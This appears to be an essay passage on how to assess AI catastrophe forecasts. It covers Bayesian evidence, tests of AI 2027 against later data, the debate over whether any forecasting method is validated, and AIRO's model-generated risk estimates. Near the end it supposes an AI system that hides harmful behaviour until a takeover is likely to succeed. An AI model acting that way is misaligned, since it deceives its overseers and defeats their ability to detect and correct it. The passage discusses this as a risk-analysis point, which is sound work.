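Mortera and Thompson think there was only a 5 per cent chance that the defendant would invent a Samoan killer if he was guilty and didn't know about the DNA result. They assume he certainly would if he was guilty and did know. Suppose the DNA result is 100 times as probable if the killer was Samoan as if he wasn't. With their other figures, his story and the DNA result together multiply the odds that he was only a witness by 20 if he spoke without knowing the result, but by only 1.5 if he knew it. Based on the rest of the evidence, the probability of guilt is 97 per cent. Adding the story and the DNA result lowers it to 65 per cent if he didn't know the result, but only to 96 per cent if he did.

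The order of events matters because it determines what the defendant could have used to construct his story. Similarly, a forecaster should ask how likely a scenario would be to fit the evidence if it were wrong. Anyone writing about AI in April 2025 could make a story fit the trends up to that date, whether it ended in rapid progress or stagnation. Those trends therefore can't help us choose between the stories unless one needed much less plausible assumptions to fit them.

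Data from after April 2025 can help test the speed of progress that *AI 2027* predicted. Suppose that measuring progress at around 65 per cent of that speed had a probability of 0.2 if *AI 2027* was right about the speed and 0.5 if a slower scenario was. The ratio of 0.4 would be moderate evidence against the predicted speed. Most of the trends did move in the direction *AI 2027* predicted, but the slower scenario predicted that direction too.

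Using later data does not guarantee a fair test. Mortera and Thompson cite the philosopher Syrjänen, who argues that questionable research practices can distort evidence whether it was gathered before or after a theory. *AI 2027* was graded by the people who wrote it, so they had to decide how to score their own vaguer claims. They published their method and a partly unfavourable result, but an outside grader using criteria fixed in 2025 would provide better evidence.

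The group also updates its forecasting model as new data arrives. The model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be, and people disagree about whether the trend will accelerate. The group therefore added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. A new METR reading can test a prediction the group made before seeing it, but once the group has used that reading to update the model, the model's agreement with it is no longer evidence for the model.

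### The objection that no method has been validated

A probability based on weak evidence is unreliable, however well the evidence is organised. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters have no sound basis for the probabilities they give to human extinction from AI. When they reposted the essay in October 2026, they said that the estimates had become no more rigorous and that policymakers should know that no validated method supports them.

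They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often such impacts occur from thousands of small ones and the physics that relates an impact's size to its frequency. No comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, which people could trust only if the forecasters had a good record on similar questions.

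Narayanan and Kapoor think such a record is impossible to establish for very rare events. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability, while G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F would score better under the logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

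Those numbers depend heavily on the design of the test. If F and G forecast the same events, their scores differ only on events where G rounded up. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 events would then be enough under either rule, and about 1,000 if the test included only events with true probabilities below 1 per cent. Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer events. If someone gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts are suspect, because correct forecasts would produce that result only about one time in twenty.

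Scoring can therefore show whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events in general. It can't show that a good record on bank failures or epidemics carries over to AI takeover, so that part of the objection remains. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, for which forecasters can build a track record, so their objection is weakest at stages 1 and 2 of the five-stage tree. The incidents of 2026 have provided some comparable cases for stages 3 and 4, but there are still none for stage 5.

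A single unsupported stage can account for most of the uncertainty in the path probability. Suppose the first four stages have a joint probability between 0.15 and 0.25, and the fifth could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5. The path probability then lies between 0.0015 and 0.125, so the highest value is about 83 times the lowest. If the fifth stage were known exactly, the highest value would be only about 1.7 times the lowest. The risk modellers at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also found no consensus on method, so this criticism doesn't come only from outsiders.

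In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities complement scenario planning and qualitative forecasts, and that they let people check who predicts AI progress accurately. This is convincing for the early stages, where forecasters get answers within a few years. Such checks help less with extinction, because nobody would survive to score the forecast.

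A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but this is also a judgement about a unique future, and they have no validated method for making it either. Their main defence is the political principle that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. One can accept this principle and still think that the risk is high, because it only concerns who has to provide the evidence. Unreliable evidence for a high probability doesn't make a low estimate more reliable.

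The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a related objection in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026). She notes that nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a separate study of 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. She concludes that people are "clueless" and that we can learn little about the world from the predictions.

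Part of that gap arises because one question covers an extra century and includes catastrophes with survivors. The rest means that at least one group is badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the gap alone. Weighting both groups equally, and ignoring the difference between the questions, gives about 15 per cent, so their disagreement is a poor reason to treat the risk as negligible.

Another reader of the essay argued that AI risk has no clear baseline. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies need controllable systems to have a useful product, so they improve safety in the normal course of business. This problem is easier to see in a scenario tree, where a probability for stage 4 means little until the forecaster specifies which safeguards developers will use and what governments will require.

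### Learning about large losses from smaller ones

Insurers also have to price disasters that have little historical record. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would force someone to specify the events and losses. It wouldn't validate the probabilities, but insurers could compare their assumptions about smaller attacks with actual claims.

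The Forecasting Research Institute applies a similar idea in its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes AI systems' forecasts of catastrophes. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO gives four leading models from different families the same questions and reports the median answer. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models search for their own sources every week and give a short rationale with each probability. A reader can therefore check whether several forecasts rely on the same report.

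These were the forecasts on 10 September 2026 for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity. The institute's human experts answered a similar question earlier in the year.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models (median) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Human experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. These are probably not four independent forecasts, because the models may find the same sources and have learned from much of the same text. The median also doesn't show how much the answers differ. If the lowest answer were right, the risk would be a quarter of the published figure.

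AIRO also includes questions about smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The columnist Tim Harford sees this as an advantage, since people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's human panel answered a comparable question about smaller AI disasters in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

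When a smaller disaster could lead to a global catastrophe, a forecaster can treat the path as two stages. Suppose the forecaster gives the smaller disaster an 8 per cent chance by 2030, and the global catastrophe a 6 per cent chance if the smaller disaster occurs. The combined probability is 0.48 per cent. If smaller disasters have happened only half as often as the forecaster predicted, the first estimate should fall to 4 per cent and the combined probability to 0.24 per cent. The 6 per cent estimate remains untested, and it is the one Narayanan and Kapoor are most sceptical about.

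A forecaster could try to estimate the rate of extreme AI incidents by extending the trend from smaller ones, as astronomers do. Suppose incidents costing at least $1 billion occur once a year, and each tenfold increase in that threshold makes them five times rarer. Incidents costing at least $100 trillion, five tenfold steps higher, would then occur about once in 3,000 years. If each step made them three times rarer, they would occur about once in 240 years, and if each made them ten times rarer, once in 100,000 years. With data on only a few incidents, a forecaster couldn't rule out any of these rates.

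Extending the trend also assumes that large losses happen in the same way as small ones. This assumption is reasonable for asteroids, and perhaps for software failures that spread. But an AI system trying to take control might avoid visible harm until it was likely to succeed, so a year with few incidents would be weak evidence against stage 5. Small incidents can also make large ones less likely by prompting developers to improve their safeguards.

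AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecast how the best AI system in March 2027 would score on an index of AI capabilities. When the models assumed a score at the upper quartile of their own forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a risk of 0.47 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. This factor deserves less trust than the unconditional forecasts, because the models must answer a conditional question and predict AI progress, the two tasks that Alexander identifies as weak points for AI forecasters.

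Harford questions whether such figures lead to better decisions even when they are accurate. He describes a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether people would meet it with its mainframes or with laptops and game consoles. AIRO's total for AI catastrophe has the same limitation because it combines misuse, accidents and loss of control. A government can't tell from it whether to spend money on protecting laboratories, testing AI agents or preparing to shut them down.
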